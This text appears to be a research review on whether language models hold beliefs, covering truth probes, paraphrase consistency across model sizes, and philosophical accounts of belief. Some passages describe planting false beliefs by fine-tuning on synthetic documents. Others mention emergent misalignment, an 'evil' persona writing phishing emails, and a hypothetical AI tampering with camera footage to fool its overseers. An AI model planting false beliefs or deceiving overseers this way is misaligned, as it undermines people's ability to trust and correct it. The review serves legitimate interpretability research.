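All these experiments depend on the training having worked, which researchers have to establish by testing the model. Smith and colleagues had hoped to use planted beliefs as ground truth for evaluating lie detectors, but concluded that checking whether a model holds a planted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other. Training makes certain outputs more likely, but to call the result a belief, a researcher needs evidence that it is general and robust, like the evidence Slocum and colleagues provide. Anyone who doubts that such evidence is enough for ordinary beliefs will also doubt that it is enough for planted ones.

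The problem gets worse if the training rewards passing the test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe whatever fact was placed in a tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that followed the fact without citing the tag rose from 9% to 86%. They also translated the activations in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these terms when the tag held a falsehood, while the trained model produced about as few as it did for true facts.

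The trained model believed the tag by that internal measure. But when users pushed back, it abandoned the false facts more readily than models trained on documents about one fact. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following the tag without mentioning it, which raised its scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief.

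Planting one belief can also disturb others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained chat models on documents that described an invented behaviour and mentioned invented companies and products. The models came to believe that those companies were real, as were other invented companies that the documents never mentioned. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. A truth probe trained on unrelated facts also became worse at telling real things from made-up ones, with the average gap between its scores for the two falling from 30 points to 10. Researchers who test a probe on such a model therefore cannot assume that the model's other beliefs are intact.

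Planted states may also be easier to find than ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues found that training on the documents alone left traces of the planted fact in the activations even when the model processed unrelated web pages. Mixing in ordinary text reduced these traces. They could also plant facts with the smallest possible low-rank update, which changes each affected table of weights along a single direction, if they repeated the training ten times. A model's information about Paris comes from a vast number of texts, is mixed in with everything else it learned, and may have no such compact form. Even among the quirky models, the best probe recovered more after low-rank fine-tuning than after fine-tuning all the weights (76% compared with 69%).

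A probe that misses a planted belief has probably failed at an easy task, but one that finds it might still miss a belief acquired in the ordinary way. To make the test more realistic, Nutter and colleagues train the model on the documents before it has become a chat assistant, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. In Qwen3-14B, this planted belief in the invented companies as firmly as the usual method does, but it left a 19-point gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things, about twice the gap the usual method leaves.

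## Comparisons across model sizes and capability levels

Many of the failures described so far occurred in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. If these failures occur because the models are weak, answers should become more consistent and truth directions more general as models grow. Several groups have tested this by comparing models of different sizes, mostly within one family.

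### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

A more accurate model agrees with itself more often even if its answers to different wordings are independent. If its accuracy on yes-or-no questions is p, the calculation that Farquhar and colleagues applied to CCS and PCA gives

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.58 when p is 0.7 and 0.905 when p is 0.95. A larger model could therefore go from 58% agreement to over 90% just by getting more questions right. Only agreement above the expected level is evidence of something more stable, and a standard correction (Cohen's kappa) measures it:

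corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The result is 0 if accuracy explains all the agreement and 1 if the answers always match. For example, a model that always answers half the questions correctly and guesses on the rest is right 75% of the time. Its answers also match 75% of the time, because they always match on the first half and match half the time on the others. The expected agreement from accuracy alone is 62.5%, so the corrected agreement is 0.33. A model with firm but false beliefs also scores above zero, as it should.

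### Consistency of answers across sizes

Faghih and colleagues included six sizes of Qwen3 in their paraphrase audit and concluded that larger models are more consistent. They compared the mark for each original question with the most common mark across its wordings. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the two marks differed for 17.7% of questions with the smallest model and 4.1% with the largest.

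Their agreement figures can also be corrected for accuracy. The smallest model got 62.7% of the original GSM8K questions right, and 60.3% when scored by its most common result. If these two scores were unrelated, they would match on 0.627 × 0.603 + 0.373 × 0.397 = 53% of questions. They matched on 82%, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.63. The table shows the same calculation for every model size, with reasoning mode off. TruthfulQA has a third mark, "not attempted", so its expected agreement has three terms.

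| Qwen3 size | GSM8K, observed | GSM8K, expected | GSM8K, corrected | TruthfulQA, observed | TruthfulQA, expected | TruthfulQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82% | 53% | 0.63 | 78% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 89% | 71% | 0.61 | 77% | 40% | 0.62 |
| 4B | 94% | 83% | 0.66 | 81% | 34% | 0.71 |
| 8B | 95% | 86% | 0.66 | 84% | 38% | 0.75 |
| 14B | 97% | 88% | 0.72 | 88% | 49% | 0.77 |
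| 32B | 96% | 87% | 0.67 | 86% | 48% | 0.74 |

On GSM8K, most of the improvement disappears after the correction. The larger models solve more problems, but their remaining errors depend on the wording almost as much as the smallest model's do. The increase on TruthfulQA is real, and nearly all of it occurs between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each TruthfulQA figure is based on fewer than 400 questions, so differences of a few hundredths could be noise.

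Uncorrected figures can rank the models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, the mark changed on 9% of questions for the smallest model and 15% for the largest, which makes the smallest look more consistent. But the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the original questions, and a refusal was its most common result on 98%. Its corrected agreement is 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the largest model. This difference is still weak evidence about beliefs, because the largest model answered only 4% of the questions correctly, and most of its agreement is about which questions it attempted.

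Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, makes the model more capable without changing its size. On TruthfulQA, turning it on raised corrected agreement in the four smaller models (from 0.75 to 0.81 at 8 billion parameters) but lowered it in the two larger ones (from 0.74 to 0.70 at 32 billion). These results do not suggest that more capability always brings more stable answers, though the comparison is rough because the reasoning results cover fewer questions.

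*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compared larger models on multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wordings, and the model saw each wording with its options in eight different orders. Choi calculated the model's accuracy for each wording and then the standard deviation of the three accuracies, which is 0 if the wording makes no difference. The table shows the average standard deviation in percentage points, converted back from Choi's logarithmic score.

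| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, spread across wordings | Maths, accuracy | Maths, spread across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 22 | 74% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 11 | 86% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 10 | 93% | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 14 | 94% | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 87% | 11 | 94% | 6 |

The large difference between the two smaller Llama models partly results from how Choi chose the questions. He kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in all eight orders with one or two of the three wordings, but not with all three. This guarantees that the 8B model looks inconsistent. The comparison between the 70B and 405B models avoids most of this problem, and it shows that the spread hardly changed on knowledge questions. The spread fell on mathematics, but accuracy rose towards 100%, which leaves less room for results to differ between wordings.

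Qwen3 30B was less consistent than the 4B model on mathematics, but it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not clearly the larger model.

Choi also improved consistency without changing model size. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fitted. The spread fell from 22 to 16 points on knowledge questions and from 26 to 20 on mathematics, but accuracy on mathematics dropped from 74% to 69%. The training seems to have taught the model a routine for giving matching answers, without necessarily making it more certain which answer is right.

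*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent across paraphrases, with a correlation of −0.51. The trend reversed among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters. A weak model that nearly always picks the same option would be consistent but inaccurate, which could explain the negative correlation. Each data point was one model on one dataset, so differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

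### Truth directions in small and large Llama 2 models

The best-known comparison of internal representations across model sizes is Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They chose simple statements that all three models were likely to understand, to reduce the effect of differences in knowledge. They then plotted the activations for statements such as "x is larger than y" along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The truth directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in the 13B model but not in the 70B model.

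These plots show only the most salient features, so the 7B model may have a truth direction that accounts for too little variation to appear. Transfer tests can detect such a direction, and transfer also improved with model size when averaged over all of Marks and Tegmark's test sets. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, with each of three training methods.

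They also compared the 13B and 70B models in their steering experiment, which shifts the activations over a Spanish statement to change the model's verdict. The table shows how far each direction moved the model's verdict on false statements towards its verdict on true ones, and vice versa.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
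|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated: fitted probe | 33% | 52% | 61% | 100% |
| Cities, plain and negated: difference of averages | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| Cities, plain and negated: CCS | 31% | 73% | 55% | 96% |
| Numbers, larger and smaller: fitted probe | 7% | 13% | 54% | 102% |
| Numbers, larger and smaller: difference of averages | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Numbers, larger and smaller: CCS | 8% | 17% | 57% | 102% |

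The difference-of-averages direction for cities was already very effective in the 13B model and slightly less effective in the 70B model, so the larger model did not respond more strongly to every direction. Agreement between the methods changed more. In the 13B model, the effect depended heavily on the method and the training data, but in the 70B model all six directions moved the verdict on true statements by between 95% and 103%. Choosing the wrong method would therefore have badly misled a researcher about the smaller model, but much less so about the larger one.

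This looks like the convergence we would expect between rival probes if the larger model had one well-defined representation of truth. But the comparison covers only two models and one set of test statements. In the 70B model, the direction from texts without factual claims also moved the verdict on false statements by 68%, though on true ones by only 27%. Part of the effect may therefore still come from how probable a text is.

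### Transfer to negated statements

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* extends the comparison to newer models and offers a different explanation for the failures with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. It argues that the inconsistency comes from the model rather than the probes, and that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models.

The evidence comes from eight Llama models, a base and a chat version at each of four sizes. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions. They repeated this for six topics and counted a test as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

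| Models | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards, which supports the view that the choice of probe was not the problem. However, the criterion for success is so lenient that an AUROC of 0.55 would meet it, even though that is far too low to show that plain and negated statements share a truth direction.

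The choice of layer may also explain some failures. The researchers probed each model at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group, which was layer 12 or 13 for the Llama 3.1 8B models. In the chat version, Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction overtook the polarity-sensitive one only after layer 12. Probing a few layers later might have turned some failures into successes. Llama 2 7B had no clear best layer, except for statements about Spanish words.

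Size alone cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results either. Their model, LLaMA 30b, had over twice as many parameters as Llama 2 13B, in which the probes transferred on four topics. But LLaMA 30b was older and may have been less capable despite its size.

The paper also tested transfer to logical combinations and question answering, but only in Llama 3.1 8B, so these results don't show how transfer varies with model size. Probes trained on single statements, both plain and negated, worked better on statements joined by "and" than on those joined by "or" for three of the topics. They generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on exam questions. The researchers then used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. It accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers.

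### Altered text becomes harder for a probe in the largest Llama

Haller and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. For the neural network probe on altered true/false statements, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was about −0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 in the 70B version, the steepest of the ten models. They conclude that scale may make truth representations less robust. But P(True), which uses the model's own verdict, became slightly more robust with size.

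The slope may be steep because familiarity was measured by perplexity. A better language model should predict misspelled text more accurately, so its perplexity may rise less. If AUROC falls by the same amount in two models but perplexity rises half as much in the larger one, the larger model's slope is twice as steep. But this would also make P(True) look worse in the larger model, so it cannot explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

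A more likely explanation is that the probe became less suited to the model. Llama 3.1 70B has twice as many activations per token as the 8B version, but the number of training statements stayed the same, so a neural network probe can more easily learn accidental patterns. P(True) needs no training and can draw on all the model's layers. If the larger model still judges altered statements well, it must have information about their truth that the probe misses. However, P(True) prompts the model for a judgement, so the model may work out the truth only when asked.

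Their finding that negation does not harm retrained probes is also relevant to the explanation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. The finding holds for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model in which probes trained on plain statements failed to transfer on two topics. On those topics, the model may therefore have the information but still fail the standard of uniformity.

### Size, training and data

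A 70B model usually differs from an 8B model in more than size, and models from different generations also differ in their data and training. Llama 2 13B and the newer, smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the same number of successful topics in the negation test, so something other than size must have contributed.

Training on text is clearly necessary for these probes to work. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested Llama 3.1 8B with random weights and found that probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. They all reached 1.0 with the trained weights, although the number of parameters was the same.

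*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how training data could produce a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so knowing that one statement was false helped to predict the next. The model first memorized individual facts, within a few training steps. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which then improved its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues also found signs of the same pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

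If large models learn in this way, a model could learn many facts before it develops a general representation of truth, and longer training or different data could produce that representation without making the model larger. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would test this while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

Post-training improves probe results in some cases and worsens them in others. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on one more topic than the base version, but the smaller sizes showed no difference. Laubrock found that fine-tuning greatly improved transfer to negated statements in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, whereas Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred worse to sycophantic lies in chat models than in their base versions. A comparison of a small base model with a large chat model could therefore show an improvement or decline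 caused by post-training rather than scale.

The three probe comparisons also leave out the strongest models. The largest models in each have 70 billion parameters, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its hypothesis is untested on more advanced models such as GPT-4. Audits of answers, by contrast, have included models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. We therefore cannot assume that the trend in truth directions continues in those models, even where their answers are more consistent.

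### What a rising trend can show

Comparisons across sizes keep the method roughly the same and change the model. If the results improve, the simplest explanation is that something about the model has improved. A rising trend is therefore not direct evidence for the weak-method reading, which predicts that better methods will give better results on the same model. Beliefs that become determinate only in stronger models would fit the trend. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one degree of belief predicted the answers of capable models much better than those of weak ones would fit it too.

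But the improvement could also come from a representation that is easier for probes to read. Suppose a small model represents the truth of plain and negated statements along two separate directions, and a large model uses one direction for both. A probe trained on plain statements would transfer to negated statements only in the large model, even if both models had equally settled beliefs about every statement. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this explains at least some of the trend, because training the probe on new data or using a later layer recovered much of what simpler tests had missed.

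It is more plausible that Llama 2 7B lacks beliefs, since probes failed to transfer on every topic and true and false statements were hard to separate on most of them. But these comparisons did not test whether the model's own answers about the same statements were stable. A better test would use facts on which a small and a large model both give the same answer under every wording, and train probes on each model's best layer with a varied set of statements. If the probe readings were still less consistent in the small model, unstable answers could not be the reason, and the method would more likely be at fault. If weaker models lack beliefs, the failures should instead be concentrated on facts where the small model's answers also change with the wording.

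## Do the failures show missing beliefs or weak methods?

Two researchers could agree about every result so far and still disagree about whether language models have beliefs. They might expect different results from better probes, define "belief" differently, or disagree about whether the believer is the model, a single conversation or a character the model plays.

### Arguments that there is no belief to find

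One argument for the no-belief reading starts from the task a language model performs. Shanahan pointed out that a bare-bones model, as opposed to the chatbot a company builds around it, only predicts how a piece of text might continue. When it completes "The city of Paris is in" with "France", it gives a likely next word, and it can't visit Paris to check. In Levinstein and Herrmann's summary of his position, such a model may contain information about the world but does not make judgements.

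This argument does not depend on the experiments, because a model with a truth direction that transferred perfectly to every kind of sentence would still only predict text. If the argument is sound, neither the failures of probes nor the success of better ones would affect it.

The argument from incoherence does depend on the failures:

1. A system that believes a claim treats it in much the same way across different wordings, related questions and decisions.
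2. Language models often fail to do this.
3. The inconsistencies remain when researchers improve their methods.
4. Therefore models have no determinate belief about many claims.

Smolin and Wilder cite three findings that others have used to question models' coherence: choices that change with the framing of a problem, mismatched bets in Pal and colleagues' tests, and probabilities that broke basic rules in Zhu and Griffiths's tests.

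The usual reply is that people are incoherent too. In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker answers that the beliefs researchers get from people also depend on the method and do not always explain what those people decide. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people chose differently between the same medical programmes when the description mentioned deaths instead of lives saved, but we don't conclude that they had no beliefs about the programmes.

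Some apparent framing effects may be reasonable. Levinstein and Herrmann mention economists who argue that people in such experiments pick up information from the way the experimenter describes the options. If a doctor talks about deaths rather than survivors, a patient might infer that the treatment is dangerous. A model could likewise treat everything in a prompt as evidence, and some of its apparent instability would then be updating on that evidence.

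The comparison with people shows that step 1 can't require perfect coherence, but it doesn't show how much incoherence is too much. Someone who falls for a framing effect will still give the same home address however you ask, and we credit people with beliefs when they give many such stable answers. Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because several inconsistencies went away with better methods. For example, Bürger and colleagues overcame the problem with negated statements by including some in the training data.

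A more demanding argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concept in *Assertion and Belief*, using Moore's paradox. The paradox is that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies the belief.

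Zheng and colleagues built 200 sentences of this kind and asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. The models also distinguished asserting something from reading it aloud. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

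But the models did not seem to reach these verdicts by thinking about Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker could say in a given state of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker could be in after saying it. The answers to the two questions did not match, and reasoning made mismatches more frequent. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in over 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

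On Davidson's view, this result counts against the models having beliefs. Anyone who thinks that dogs or babies have beliefs will reject that view, since dogs and babies presumably lack the concept of belief. The test was also about a fictional speaker's beliefs, not the models' own. Still, the result is a reason to give little weight to what models say about their own beliefs, because a model can learn how people talk about belief without applying what it learned to a speaker's state of mind.

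### Arguments for blaming the methods

Levinstein and Herrmann answer the argument from the task by noting that a model whose only goal is to predict text may do better if it keeps track of what is true. Similarly, an investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies because accurate beliefs help her make money. For example, a guidebook to Paris is easier to predict for a model that represents Paris as being in France.

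This shows only that a model could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point to theoretical work on when an agent does better by learning about its environment before acting. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. For example, in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, a truth direction developed because it helped with prediction. But tracking the truth does not always help most. A model predicting posts on a forum of conspiracy theorists gains more from tracking what they believe.

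The case for weak methods rests on this argument and on failures that better methods have fixed. Cluster normalization made CCS much less vulnerable to random words, and training on both allies and rivals corrected the reversed readings in Jayabahu's game. If truth is useful to models, and many failures came from the method, then the remaining failures may have the same cause.

A researcher can always blame the method when a probe fails. If it fails at layer 12, she can try layer 16, then more varied training data, then a nonlinear probe. If she blames the method every time, no result can count against the model having a belief. A more powerful probe may also succeed where there is no belief to find, as Laubrock's word-counting classifier did.

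To avoid this, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the success of the probe in question. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are one candidate, but they apply to a particular probe, so they can't rule out a better probe. Planted beliefs are another, but they run into the circularity that Smith and colleagues described. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match internal representations or circuits with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that such research needs a basis in behaviour. A researcher could follow this advice by first checking that a model's answers and decisions about a claim are consistent. A probe's failure on that claim would be good evidence of a weak method only if they were.

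Researchers can also limit how much they adjust the method after seeing the results. They could use statements about cities to choose the layer, the training data and the type of probe, then test the resulting probe once on statements about medicines, plants and sport. If the probe works on these subjects, earlier failures probably came from poor choices of method. If every new subject needs its own adjustment, the model may have no general representation of truth.

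### Who or what holds the belief

On the relative-belief reading, beliefs must be coherent, but the coherent beliefs may belong to something other than the model as a whole. Andreas gave an early version of this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), arguing that models predicting the next word sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these inferred states then influence what the models write. For example, a model halfway through an astrologer's column may use the belief that Mars affects people's careers, which would belong to the astrologer the model has inferred.

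In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers which entity in a conversation with a language model could be the one that has beliefs. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the model partly because its behavior varies so much across contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may run on several servers and one server may handle many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches to a different model mid-conversation.

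Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, which would be too little for a lasting mind. They reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every token and uses them, through attention, to produce later tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such connections at the 101st token, each carrying 128 numbers. A different model can't use these stored results and has to compute its own from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models replaces one mind with another.

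They also propose two candidates based on personas. They use "persona" to mean a stable pattern of behaviour that one can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. An instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. A model-persona is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona in any conversation. The table shows when each candidate would remain the same believer.

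| Candidate | After a change of persona | In a new conversation | After a switch to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual instance | Yes | No | No |
| Thread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instance-persona | No | No | No |
| Model-persona | No | Yes, if the same persona returns | No |

If the believer in Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation is the virtual instance, we would say that it changed its mind, but if the believer is an instance-persona, we would say that one believer replaced another.

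In a small experiment on how a persona persists, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to speak as if it were conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards its usual assistant persona. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore depended partly on the stored results, not just the words of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiment as preliminary, and it did not test beliefs about ordinary facts.

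The evidence on whether truth representations vary with the persona is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin take Lampinen and colleagues' results to show that these representations do vary. But they also describe work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models that convincingly played historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact. Those representations changed more broadly after emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that many roles are shallow and sit on top of a deeper persona. If so, a model playing Charles Darwin would not adopt Darwin's beliefs, but a lasting change of persona might change what the model represents as true.

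The relative-belief reading has a problem similar to that of blaming the method. If every contradiction counts as a change of believer, all believers are consistent by definition. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this by requiring a persona to recur in unrelated contexts and to resist change, though they acknowledge that the evidence for such distinct personas is partial. Their two persona views have other problems. A new persona in the same conversation can still draw on everything stored under the old one. Similarly, a person whose character changes after a brain injury may keep their memories, and we would normally consider them the same person. A model-persona could also believe a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another if two users gave it conflicting information.

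### Belief as prediction and belief as representation

How much the failures matter also depends on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, we find out what a system believes by working out which beliefs make sense of its behaviour, and there is no further fact to discover. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism does not require a believer to be conscious, sentient or intelligent, and that very simple creatures could qualify.

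Representationalists also care about prediction, but they require an internal state that has the right content and functions as a belief. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, and the model later leaves nuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist might say that the model formed a belief about the allergy and used it. A representationalist would also want to find a representation of the allergy that helped produce the recipe.

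Interpretationists and representationalists can draw different conclusions from the same data. Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicted a capable model's answers to 16 prompts, which is the kind of evidence an interpretationist asks for. A representationalist would still want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to that number. If a probe gives different readings for two wordings of a claim but the model's answers and decisions don't change, an interpretationist has no reason to doubt that the model holds the belief. A representationalist has to work out whether the model represents the claim in two ways or the probe has missed a shared representation.

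A model could also have good representations and still lack beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. But they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and a model might behave too erratically to have them. Their conclusion on this point is tentative. On their view, Marks and Tegmark's success in steering verdicts along a truth direction would not show that a model has beliefs unless its behaviour were also stable.

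Chalmers tries to set the dispute aside by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He allows that models may lack quasi-beliefs in areas where their behaviour is inconsistent, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein for an approach that might make this decision unnecessary, because there may be nothing left to explain once we have described how people use a word and related words.

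### In-between belief

So far, the question has been whether a model believes a claim. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that even for people, this question often has no yes-or-no answer. On his account, believing something means having enough of a believer's typical dispositions, such as saying it when asked, acting on it, drawing conclusions from it and feeling surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone with some of these dispositions but not others is in a state of in-between belief. For example, a person who is slowly forgetting a former neighbour's surname may recognize it on a list but fail to recall it at a party.

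Schwitzgebel's account fits some of the hardest cases in the evidence, such as Slocum and colleagues' model that used an inverse cube law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others. On this account, we can describe the model's state by saying what it does in each situation, without finding out which view was its real one. However, some of the dispositions typical of belief involve conscious feelings, and nobody knows whether a language model has such feelings.

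Someone with an in-between belief may act with confidence in one situation and with doubt in another. This is different from uncertainty. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain has a definite degree of belief, and should bet and plan accordingly. Neither a probe output of 0.5 nor a single question about probability can distinguish in-between belief from uncertainty.

This account partly supports the no-belief reading, because an in-between state is not a determinate belief. But it does not support the idea that models know nothing, because a model may still behave predictably in each kind of situation. The account also applies to one claim at a time, so a model may fully believe that Paris is in France and have only an in-between belief about a planted law of physics.

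### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different predictions for four kinds of test. Joint training here means training one probe on many subjects and kinds of text together.

| Test | No determinate belief | Weak methods | Relative beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The probe fits its training subjects but often fails on new ones. | With varied data, the probe also works on new subjects. | The probe works on new subjects in the same context, but may fail when the context changes. |
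| Rewording | Answers and probe readings both change. | Answers stay the same, and readings do too once the probe is good enough. | Both stay the same within a context and can change between contexts. |
| Planted beliefs | The model repeats the claim but does not apply it consistently. | The model applies the claim consistently, and better probes detect it. | The model applies the claim only in the context or role in which it learned it. |
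| Scale | If only weak models lack beliefs, answers and readings become consistent together as models improve. | Better probes give consistent readings in small models too. | Larger models become more consistent within a context but still differ between contexts. |

Success on new subjects is more informative than success on the training subjects, which may come from a blend like the one suspected in Ying and colleagues' general direction. Bürger and colleagues succeeded on new subjects with simple statements, which favours the view that failures on such statements reflect weak methods rather than missing beliefs. Azizian and colleagues did not succeed on new subjects, but they tested for answer correctness, which is a less direct test of belief.

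Rewording claims would distinguish the explanations best if researchers compared the model's answer and the probe's reading for each claim, but most studies measured only one. Haller and colleagues measured both, and found that both generally got worse on unfamiliar text. This looks like the pattern in the first column, unless the model failed to recognize the altered claims.

The results for planted beliefs vary by claim. Plausible false facts were planted successfully, which is hard to explain if models never have determinate beliefs. The result for the inverse cube law fits the no-belief reading better, and the results for claims that a model learned only as a pretence fit the relative-belief reading.

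The evidence on model scale is mixed. More capable models behave more coherently, which fits the view that only weak models lack determinate beliefs. But retrained probes succeed in Llama 3.1 8B, and this fits the view that the failures come from weak probing methods.

No single interpretation explains all of these failures. Weak methods best explain most of the failures with simple facts, where a better probe found the information in the activations. They are a less convincing explanation where the model's own behaviour is contradictory. The relative-belief interpretation most naturally explains probe results that reverse during a conversation, though nobody has yet shown that the results stay reversed under different wordings.

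### What a method could aim to report

If a model has no single belief to report, researchers trying to elicit its latent knowledge have to decide what to aim for instead.

One option is to report a belief only where the model has a clear one. This fits Christiano's suggestion of concentrating on straightforward cases, but the method would need a separate output for cases with no clear belief. CCS lacks one, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" category comes closer. For in-between cases, a description of the model's behavior across tests would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. For example, researchers could report that the model asserts a claim under eight wordings out of ten but never relies on it when making a decision.

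A method could also report attitudes other than belief. Chalmers calls this wider aim "propositional interpretability". According to The Decoder, it covers states such as wanting, suspecting and intending. In Christiano and colleagues' example of an AI that guards a diamond, knowing that the AI intends to make the camera footage look good would help even if its belief about the diamond were unclear.

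Interpretationism offers limited help here. Suppose that in every case people have checked, the diamond was safe and the footage showed it. We could predict the AI's actions equally well by supposing that it wants to keep the diamond safe or that it wants the footage to look good. Researchers could separate these hypotheses by behaviour alone only if they gave the AI a chance to tamper with the camera and could tell whether it had. In cases they can't check, they would need evidence from inside the system.

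If beliefs belong to personas, researchers must also distinguish what the active persona takes to be true from the information about the world in the model's activations. The persona's view helps predict what the system will do next. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a direction for preferences responded strongly to creative writing when the model acted as an ordinary assistant, and to writing a phishing email when it had an "evil" persona. A monitor that tracked the active persona in this way could warn of a dangerous change.

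But someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still there needs information about the world. A truth probe that followed the persona would mislead them if the model were playing a guard who trusted the footage. The method would have to find the signs of tampering despite the persona. Mallen and colleagues did something similar when their probes recovered most of the right answers from prompts in which the model gave Bob's wrong ones, but they could confirm this only because they already knew the right answers.
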